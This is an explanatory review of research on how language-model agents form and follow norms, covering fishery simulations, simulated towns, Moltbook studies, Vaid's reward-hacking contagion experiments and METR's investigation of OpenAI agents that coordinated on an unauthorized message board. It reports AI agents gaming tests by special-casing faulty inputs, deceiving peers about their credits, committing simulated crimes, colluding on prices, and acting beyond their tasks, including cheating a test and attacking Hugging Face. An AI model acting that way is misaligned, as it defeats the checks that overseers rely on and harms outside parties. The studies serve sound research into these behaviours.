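Each agent ends up with 32 tons. At 10 tons a month, it would have caught 120 tons in a year.

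If only one agent is greedy and catches 20 tons while the others catch 10, the 40 tons left grow to 80. To get the lake back to 100, the group has to leave 50 tons the next month, so each agent can catch only 6 tons instead of 10. The greedy agent gains 10 tons and then loses 4, while the others each lose 4. This is a social dilemma, although the greedy agent also reduces its own future catch.

### How early and later models managed the lake

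Piatti and colleagues also simulated a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute, using the same arithmetic. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 per cent. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never did, and several of them used up the whole resource in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their catches. In support, they reported that groups lasted significantly longer when agents got a hint about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. The hint, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), includes the exact amount the group can safely take. *Theory of Scene* (2026) omits it from its own version of the game because the hint gives agents the reasoning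 they are supposed to produce. Agents also overused the resource 21 per cent less when they could talk, and most of what they said was negotiation.

Piatti and colleagues tested whether the restraint was robust by giving four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a pattern, then adding a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In some runs, however, the newcomer began with a large catch and reduced it after the others talked to it. The group's reaction to a breach is better evidence of a norm than the size of the catch.

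Newer models seem to do much better, although the rules of the tests differ. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the fishery where each agent needs seven units of fish a round to stay in the game. The fishery lasted all 12 rounds, with at least one agent remaining, in 72.5 per cent of runs. GovSim's 13 models averaged about 13 per cent, but that figure includes the pasture and the river, where the models did worse.

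### Laws that agents write and vote on

Rehm then let the agents make laws. After each harvest, an agent could propose a law, such as a catch limit or a fine, written as a short computer program. Software tested the program on a copy of the game, the agents voted, and any law that won a majority ran automatically in every later round. The share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent. This is only weak evidence that the laws helped, since the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.21).

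In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a round to five agents that need 35. Unless the group has savings, an agent has to leave or starve. Laws raised the share of runs that avoided starvation only from zero to 2.5 per cent. The agents often proposed exiling a member, which would have solved the problem. But across all versions of the game, they passed only 1.6 per cent of the exile laws whose preview named the agent that would have to go.

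Rehm took an exile law from one run and put it to another vote, changing only a few details. Agents approved it 8 per cent of the time when it would remove a named agent at once, and 55 per cent when the removal would come in some future crisis. A gap remained even when agents saw the full program. So how the experimenter presented a rule strongly affected whether these agents adopted it.

Two changes each raised survival without starvation to 27.5 per cent in the harshest version. When Rehm turned on extended reasoning, the agents succeeded by reducing their numbers. When he instead gave the group a treasury of 100 units, 11 of the 40 runs succeeded, and in ten of those the agents kept all five members by sharing the treasury. The agents wrote these laws themselves, but the software enforced them, as it did the contracts described earlier, so no one had to give up anything to enforce them.

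### Learning restraint without a payoff table

A model that shows restraint in GovSim may just be calculating from the rules in its prompt, or may have read about this famous dilemma in training. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore did not tell their agents how fishing would affect their payoffs, so the agents had to learn this from their own results and those of others.

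In each round, an agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing. Its catch is proportional to its effort multiplied by the stock. If R is the amount of fish left after everyone has fished, the stock then grows by

r × R × (1 − R/K),

where K is the most the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. The researchers used a harsh environment with r at 0.2 and a rich one with r at 0.6. If K is 100 and 50 tons are left, the stock grows by 5 tons in the harsh lake and 15 in the rich one, compared with 50 in GovSim. Each agent also has to eat a fixed amount per round. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent starves, so catching too little is dangerous too.

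After fishing, the agents see how a few others did and can punish any of them, though punishing reduces their own payoff. Each agent then proposes a norm in its own words. The agents vote, and all of them see the winning norm in the next round. No formula defines a violation, so the agents judge who has broken the norm. The researchers supplied the vote, the means of punishment and a starting belief for each agent. An altruistic agent might start with "Preserve the lake for future generations", and a selfish one with the aim of catching as much as possible while fish are abundant.

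They tested seven models for up to 50 rounds, with ten runs per condition.

| Model | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lasted longer if the agents started out altruistic | Often lasted close to 50 rounds, especially from a selfish start |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Lasted longer if the agents started out altruistic | Lasted about 30 rounds whatever their starting beliefs |
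| Smaller models | Collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs | Often lasted longer from a selfish start, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved |

The differences between models are more reliable in the rich lake, where DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model. In the harsh lake, the only significant difference was between GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. DeepSeek-R1 kept adjusting its proposed norms and cautiously raised the target effort late in the run, while GPT-4o hardly changed its targets.

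Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the design for three of the models. Groups lasted 16 rounds on average with neither voting nor information about how others had done, 18 with only the information, and 27 with only voting. Voting alone worked especially well for groups that started out selfish, which lasted 38 rounds, but GPT-4o's groups lasted only 17 rounds with voting alone. Seeing how others did can hurt groups that start out selfish, probably because agents copy whoever has recently caught the most.

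These comparisons show that an explicit shared norm can sustain restraint, but they don't show how much punishment contributes. The researchers switched punishment off only in simulations with simple rule-following agents, where cooperation then declined quickly.

### Choosing a group that punishes

Agents in Gupta's lake could not opt out of punishment. Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) instead let language models choose between a group with sanctions and one without. The agents played a public goods game, in which each decides how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often avoided the group with sanctions and free-rode. Some models without this kind of reasoning joined the group with sanctions and cooperated.

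A sanction can't restrain agents that are free to avoid it. This is a problem for any account in which institutions arise because agents see the need for them, since the agents best at calculating their own advantage may be the ones that don't join.

But reasoning does not always undermine cooperation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lasted longest in the rich lake. Rehm's agents also survived more often with extended reasoning, although they did so by removing members. Differences between the games may explain some of this. An agent that thinks ahead in a fishery finds that overfishing will reduce its own catch, whereas in a public goods game it may find mainly that it gains by free-riding. The studies also used different models, so this explanation is still a guess.

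### Rules in simulated towns

Other researchers have put language models in simulated towns, where they talk, move around and remember one another. Ren and colleagues (2024) gave their agents separate components for creating, spreading, evaluating and complying with norms, so the tendency to form and follow norms was part of the design. Gupta and colleagues add that it is hard to tell which mechanism produced a norm in such detailed settings.

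Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) drew attention to a more recent project, Emergence World. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a town, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. The agents could work, vote, write laws and give one another credits. They could also steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings, although the town's constitution and their instructions prohibited these acts. The table shows one representative run for each town.

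| Model running the agents | Alive after 15 days | Crime | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Extreme violence | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 15 |

The designers wrote the original rules, so these results mainly concern how well different models obey rules that nobody enforces. The headline's claim that agents turned to crime to survive is also doubtful. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the published logs and found that agents gained nothing of value from crime and that agents appeared to die from running out of energy.

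A count of crimes also gives an incomplete picture, because the Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent begged others for credits and said it had none, when the records showed it had some.

Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adapt to the norms of those around them. Grok agents broke explicit rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, but in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. However, this compares ten characters in one town with three in the other. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town with Grok agents, one character, Anchor, committed 90 per cent of the crimes in one set of runs. Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". In the original mixed town, Anchor ran on Gemini, so Grok's better record there may partly reflect which characters it played. This may not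 explain the whole difference, because at least one other character also broke rules often in the all-Grok town.

The rebuilt town also shows that punishment deters only agents that want to avoid it. Agents could report crimes, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction. In one set of runs, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents typically committed another crime within an hour of game time, and criminals sometimes attacked the agents who had reported them. Anchor's prompt largely determined what it wanted, and it treated being reported as more of the conflict it had been told to create.

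### How one accepted cheat spreads

Researchers can test whether agents adapt to those around them by keeping the model and its instructions the same and changing only what it learns about the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) did this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round it played.

The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent might write a program that checked for the test's input and returned the wrong answer the test required. This is a form of reward hacking,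 or earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions. Each submission carried an automatic label, "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents whose team's record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose team's record contained only honest work.

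Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read this sentence. Team agents with an empty record who did not read it cheated in only 4 of 68. Nobody planted the first cheats, but they depended heavily on how the experimenter described the conditions for accepting code.

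In later experiments, Vaid planted the cheats in the record, which makes it possible to measure their effect directly.

| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | Cheated after one accepted cheat | Cheated after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. So copying of this kind isn't inevitable among language models. Which models copy most may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

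### Permission or a worked example?

Vaid's main explanation is that an accepted cheat shows agents what the group tolerates. In Bicchieri's terms, the cheat changes their empirical expectations, and the label also suggests approval. The labels did affect copying, which fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

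Most agents still copied a cheat they knew had been punished. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Disapproval alone is therefore a weak defence, perhaps because an agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test.

One result suggests that teammates matter less than the headline figures imply. Luna agents copied an accepted cheat in all 84 cases when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and in 72 of 84 when it was presented as the agent's own earlier attempt. A working example and a sign of acceptance were therefore enough to produce most of the copying, and that sign came from an automatic check rather than from the other agents.

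Some agents may also have taken acceptance as evidence that the test was right. Adding a note to the record that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for Luna.

Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on the new problem when its record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Agents mostly didn't pass the tendency on through their notes, so a team that regularly replaced its agents might lose it unless the cheats stayed in the record.

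### From neighbour to neighbour

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among the agents free to choose, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Apart from the planted cheater, Vaid did not assign which agents would cheat, so the comparison between 44 and 2 per cent may exaggerate the effect of a cheating neighbour. Anything that made cheating easier in some networks would also have given agents there more cheating neighbours. Cheating also varied with the problem the agents were solving. On one problem, it rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but on the other, none of the agents free to choose ever cheated.

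The planted honest agents made up a quarter of each network, a share that has been enough to overturn a convention in some naming games. Here it did not stop one cheater's method from spreading. An agent in a naming game does badly if its name for something differs from its neighbours', but a cheat passes the test however many others are honest. The silent honest agents may even have encouraged cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record.

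Honest agents had much more influence when they posted warnings about the faulty test, which held cheating in the networks to 12 per cent instead of 30. In smaller teams with unlabelled records, one warning cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. A similar note placed in the record instead of the team chat had almost no effect.

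### Norms that serve the group and harm others

Vaid describes the automatic check as providing a "group norm". The experiments support a narrower claim, because they give no sign that agents thought their teammates ought to cheat or reacted against those who didn't. The only agents that objected to anyone's behaviour were those warning against cheating. Cheating looks more like a practice that spread by copying and weakened an existing norm, the ban in the agents' instructions.

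Cheating could still become a norm if agents began to depend on it. Suppose a team earned a shared bonus for each accepted program. An honest agent would reduce everyone's reward by failing the faulty test, so the others would have a reason to pressure it to cheat. A metanorm could strengthen that pressure just as it strengthens a ban on overfishing. The person who later relied on the program would be harmed but have no say in the norm.

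Restraint can also harm outsiders. In GovSim, five agents that limit their catch preserve the lake, and nobody outside the group loses anything. If five sellers limit their output to keep prices high, they solve a similar dilemma at their customers' expense. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that pricing agents colluded in experiments by Anthropic. Sellers that colluded perfectly would get the highest score on a test that measures only how well agents cooperate with one another.

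Outsiders therefore need some influence over what the group accepts. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a platform that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. Vaid's recommendations might have helped there. According to Vaid, some agents in a study of such a swarm reported the cheating to the others but had no way to stop it.

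## Observed behaviour of deployed agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the rules of the game and usually the agents' goals. People have also put language-model agents into shared spaces without planning what kind of society they should form. Observers can record what happens there but can't rerun it with one part removed, so it is harder to tell why the agents behave as they do.

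When an agent on a forum scolds another for advertising, the members may share a norm against it, the agent may be repeating a typical human response from its training text, or its owner may have told it to complain. The post would look the same in each case. If there is a norm, we would expect members to react to breaches and newcomers to adjust to those reactions. A response learned from human text would be present from the agent's first day, regardless of what other members did. Human prompting is the hardest to detect because observers rarely see what owners tell their agents.

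### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site much like Reddit, opened in January 2026. AI agents post, comment and vote there, while people can officially only read. The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model a lasting identity and a schedule. One file describes the agent's personality. Another, which Moltbook supplies, explains how to use the site and suggests topics, such as something the agent has helped its user with. In sessions at least four hours apart, the agent reads what others have written and decides whether to post.

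No experimenter designed Moltbook's thousands of communities, but people influenced them. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. A security flaw also let people post directly under an agent's name. The number of agents in a study of Moltbook is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent participants.

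### Warnings and complaints

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for norm enforcement in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. They counted a post as urging action if it contained any directive word, such as "run", "must" or "how to", and 18.4 per cent of posts did. They sorted the replies with a second word list, counting a comment as norm enforcement if it contained a warning such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". These warnings made up a larger share of replies to posts that urged action than of replies to other posts, although most replies to both kinds were neutral.

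This result is consistent with a shared norm against reckless instructions, but the word lists are too crude to establish one. They classify both a cake recipe and a command that deletes files as urging action. Agents may also use the word "unsafe" when they agree with a post about computer security. Developers train language models to warn people about risky actions, so an agent might give the same warning on its first day. Comparing new members with established ones would help show whether the warnings come from a shared norm or from this training.

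*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,335 agents for about a month, collecting more than a million posts and three million comments. In each of 189 large communities, a program grouped posts with similar meanings, and a language model judged whether each group followed a clear norm. The model found at least one such group in 130 communities. By this measure, however, a norm is only a recurring kind of post, so a single owner's script could produce one by publishing the same advertisement a thousand times.

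Posts belonging to mbc-20, a scheme for trading digital tokens, made up 57 per cent of all posts and 96 per cent of those on 9 February. They all contain the same short piece of code, so Feng and colleagues used them to check the language model's judgements. The groups the model described as token posts did consist almost entirely of them. This confirms that the model could recognise a repeated format, but it doesn't show whether agents expected one another to use that format.

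The reaction to the token posts is better evidence of a norm. In communities that had nothing to do with tokens, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the scheme, of which 305 were complaints. In one, the poster objected that there were "zero actual conversations" left. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 communities that had received token posts and discussed them. They also appeared in 30 of the 60 that had discussed the scheme without receiving token posts, which Feng and colleagues interpret as enforcement across community boundaries.

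These agents treated the token posts as out of place, which goes beyond a shared habit. But a complaint works as a sanction only if it can influence the offender. Token traders may never have read complaints in communities where they did not post, and a script that publishes thousands of identical messages would not respond to complaints. People have also long complained about spam on forums, so the agents had plenty of examples to learn from in training.

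### Governments, religions and short conversations

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over Moltbook's first nine days. It reports that the agents developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. At first the agents mostly introduced themselves, but from the fifth day about a third of the activity concerned governance and slightly more concerned the economy.

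These figures come from keyword searches, so they measure what agents wrote about. An agent that proposes a constitution adds to the governance count even if nobody reads the proposal. To show that an institution existed, a study would have to find agents that held roles, applied rules and changed their behaviour as a result. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or reproducing patterns from their training text.

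Other measurements suggest little coordination. Nearly half of the communities died within an hour of their creation. Only 4.1 per cent of the 148,273 pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. About 89 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and no exchange went more than four replies deep. When a post tried to manipulate its readers, 7.5 per cent of the responses warned against it or reported it, while 17 per cent discussed its ideas as philosophy.

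Rates of mutual interaction were even lower in other samples, at 2.9 per cent in MoltNet and 1.1 per cent in Ning Li's network of comments. Ning Li gives 20 to 30 per cent as typical of human social networks. Repeated meetings are therefore unlikely to sustain norms on Moltbook, although reputation still could. A simple convention needs neither repeated meetings nor reputation, as Shoham and Tennenholtz showed with randomly paired agents.

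*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers about 185,000 active agents, found many of the statistical regularities seen in human communities. Agents can show these regularities even though their conversations are shallow. Zhang and colleagues also found that activity was distributed very unequally among agents, as it is among people, but this can happen without shared rules.

### Do the agents change one another?

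A newcomer that learns a group's norms should change its behaviour as it gains experience. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether Moltbook's agents did so. They used a program that represents each post as a point, placing posts with similar meanings close together. They then divided an agent's posts into successive batches of, for example, ten. Within each batch, they picked out the posts with the highest and lowest scores from other agents' votes, and checked whether the next batch moved towards the popular posts and away from the unpopular ones. Their measure is

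NP = Δ<sub>bottom</sub> − Δ<sub>top</sub>,

where Δ<sub>bottom</sub> is the change in distance from the unpopular posts and Δ<sub>top</sub> is the change in distance from the popular ones. Suppose an agent's distance from its popular posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and its distance from its unpopular posts rises from 0.30 to 0.33. Then NP is 0.03 + 0.05, or 0.08, and the agent seems to have responded to the votes.

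The actual results clustered around zero. When Li, Li and Zhou shuffled the votes at random among the posts, they got almost the same distribution. They also compared what agents wrote before and after commenting on someone else's post. The agents' later posts moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day. No agent stayed influential for long. They conclude that what an agent writes depends mainly on its underlying model or initial prompt.

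Feng and colleagues found that agents respond strongly to rewards, posting more after their most popular post. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents change what they write about. Feng and colleagues also report that agents' posts stray further from their declared personalities after a popular post. But the votes may not be the cause, because agents drifted from their personalities during their first week anyway, with the average similarity falling from 0.509 to 0.476.

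A norm might also barely change the measure that Li, Li and Zhou used. For example, an agent could learn not to advertise in one community while the average meaning of its posts stayed almost the same. The test also covers only agents that wrote at least two full batches, or 20 posts in this example, whereas the average agent in MoltNet wrote seven. The study is therefore good evidence against broad mutual influence among the most active agents, but weaker evidence against particular local rules.

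### Testing for human influence by posting rhythm

Some of Moltbook's agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. These episodes received worldwide attention as signs of what agents do when left alone. Ning Li tested whether the agents had in fact been alone. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who tells it to post immediately disturbs the rhythm. The test uses the coefficient of variation,

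(standard deviation of the intervals between posts) / (average interval).

Ning Li classes an agent as autonomous if the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts (the standard deviation divided by the average) is below 0.5, and as human-influenced if it is above 1. Suppose an agent's posts are 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours apart. The average interval is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.63 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.16. If the intervals are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours, the average is still 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 6 hours and the coefficient is 1.5.

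The data cover Moltbook's first two weeks and 55,932 agents, of which 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. Of those classified, 15.3 per cent counted as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Ning Li traced six well-known episodes to the first account that posted about each. The table shows how much rarer each topic became after a security breach closed the site for about 44 hours.

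| Episode | Rhythm of the first account | Fall in frequency after the shutdown | Ning Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human origin |
| Promotion of cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Manifestos against humanity | In between | 7.2-fold | Human origin |
| Affectionate talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Moltbook's own instructions suggested it |
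| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account, but the test has several weaknesses. OpenClaw agents decide at each check whether to post, so their posting can be irregular without human involvement. If an agent posts at one check in three, chosen at random, its coefficient is √(1 − ⅓), or about 0.82, which puts it in the middle group. A single long silence can raise the coefficient even more. An agent with twenty four-hour intervals and one 44-hour gap has a coefficient of about 1.4, so the shutdown could make a regular agent look human-influenced if the calculation includes it.

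Other signs of human involvement do not confirm the classification. In an earlier version of the paper, Ning Li found that irregular accounts used more promotional language and more often had owners without followers, but these associations disappeared with more data and revised methods. The test therefore relies mainly on what happened when the site reopened and every agent needed a new login credential. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours, which Li attributes to owners bringing their agents back by hand. This conflicts with Li's explanation elsewhere in the paper that autonomous accounts rose over the following days because they resumed before human operators returned.

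The falls in frequency are also ambiguous. Of the 629 agents initially classified as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later period, so a topic could have become less common because autonomous agents left.

Some evidence of human influence is independent of the rhythm test. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on one day. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Three of these accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' sample. Zhang and colleagues also report that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and that 13.7 per cent of agents showed signs of coordinated control, such as numbered names or duplicate posts.

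Even if people started the religion of Crustafarianism, it could have become a norm if agents kept it going, just as Sen and Airiau's learners sustained conventions that fixed agents had started. But it made up only about 0.5 per cent of Moltbook's content before the shutdown and 0.2 per cent afterwards, and its main community had 51 subscribers. The famous episodes are therefore poor evidence that agents form norms, although the rhythm test does not prove that a person wrote any particular post.

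### Conventions on a shared message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran many agents on separate tasks and intended them to work alone. About 1,200 of them began to communicate without authorization through a shared message board, and agents used it to cheat on a test and attack the company Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how these agents organised themselves. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The transcripts give this investigation a great advantage over the Moltbook studies, because they can show what an agent considered before it followed a rule.

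One convention, the personal inbox, arose at least twice. The first agent to make one announced it to the others, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent found the main board too cluttered, made itself an inbox and invited replies there, describing this in its reasoning as a new convention. Minutes later it had a message for a third agent, saw that this agent had no inbox, and posted on the main board as usual. Some hours later, the third agent used the second agent's inbox and made its own. A fourth agent then copied the idea, and its inbox eventually received 124 entries.

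The mailbox resembles a convention in Lewis's sense, since it is useful only if others look there, and the agents chose where to write based on what their partners were doing. No human seems to have told the agents to use mailboxes. The idea clearly came from human practice, but the agents had to coordinate on it.

### Holds, vetoes and owners

The agents shared files and equipment, so one could easily undo another's work. To prevent this, they came to use a small set of terms. The "owner" of a file or job was responsible for it. Agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposed action, and STOP to tell others to stop what they were doing. A hold was much like one of Shoham and Tennenholtz's constraints, except that the agents imposed and lifted it themselves as they worked.

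In one team, only B, the owner of a shared file, was supposed to change it. The file disappeared and B did not respond. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to restore it, unsure whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. D recalled that another agent had once waited before stepping in, and decided to do the same. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D and said it would hold off making changes.

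This is some of the clearest evidence of a norm among language models. D recognised that the rule applied, looked for a precedent for breaking it, and gave others a chance to object. Its behaviour also depended on what it thought the others would accept.

In another case, an agent asked the board to approve or veto an email to an outside researcher. A second agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent did not send it. The veto procedure was the group's own, but the objection probably came from the models' training, since the group was otherwise doing many things that its members recognised as outside their tasks.

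The system also failed at times. One agent announced an important step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold. It suspected a "reckless or malign" agent and decided to restore the work and post a veto. The reactions METR describes are objections and repairs like these rather than penalties. One agent noted that many others were violating a hold but decided to keep respecting it. It seems to have been following an instruction more than acting on Bicchieri's conditional preference, unless it still believed that the others thought it ought to comply.

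### Assigning work and keeping promises

Some agents became coordinators. The most prominent took over from the agent that had founded the board, which had the same task and passed on its notes. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through other agents. Nobody had elected the coordinator or given it power to punish, so its authority depended on others' willingness to accept assignments.

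Coordinators also had agents recruit volunteers for experiments that might make the volunteers fail their own tasks. One volunteer agreed to take part and then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent argued that the result would help hundreds of agents and asked the volunteer to "please honor commit". The volunteer weighed its remaining resources against fairness and decided to go ahead, though METR did not confirm that it did.

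In Singh's terms, the volunteer was a debtor whose creditor demanded performance, though no contract or court backed the demand. In the catering experiment, language models often broke unenforced contracts, but they were instructed to maximise their own gain. The volunteer believed that an earlier mistake had already spoiled most of its chances, so it gave up less by keeping its promise than it might seem. The pressure on it still suggests that at least some agents treated a commitment as a reason to act.

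The agents also found that they could post under one another's names. Some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check that a message came from the agent that had claimed the name. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they had sent 429 signed messages by 13 July. A later group of agents found the board and adopted the practice, a small instance of newcomers learning a rule from their predecessors. However, at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

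### Where the coordination came from

As far as the transcripts show, nobody prompted the agents to set up holds or vetoes, but they may have been trained to cooperate. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but METR did not investigate how much of their behaviour this explained. About 95 per cent of the agents were also copies of a single model. METR noticed no free-riding, even though the group depended heavily on voluntary work, but identical agents trained to cooperate may never have had the incentive to free-ride that people have.

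Agents could understand one another's messages so quickly because words such as "owner" and "veto" come from human organisations, and language models have learned how people use them. The agents still had to settle among themselves which of them owned a file, when a hold had lapsed and what counted as a fair warning.

Agents also looked to one another when deciding whether to join in. One agent recognised that an action was outside its task but continued because its own task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". Vaid's experiments produced a similar effect by showing agents a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

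METR's examples don't show how common such behaviour was. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well coordinated the group was. METR doesn't report how often the group's agents respected holds, either overall or when they would have benefited from ignoring them. The incident therefore shows that language models can create and follow their own rules, but not how reliably those rules restrain them.
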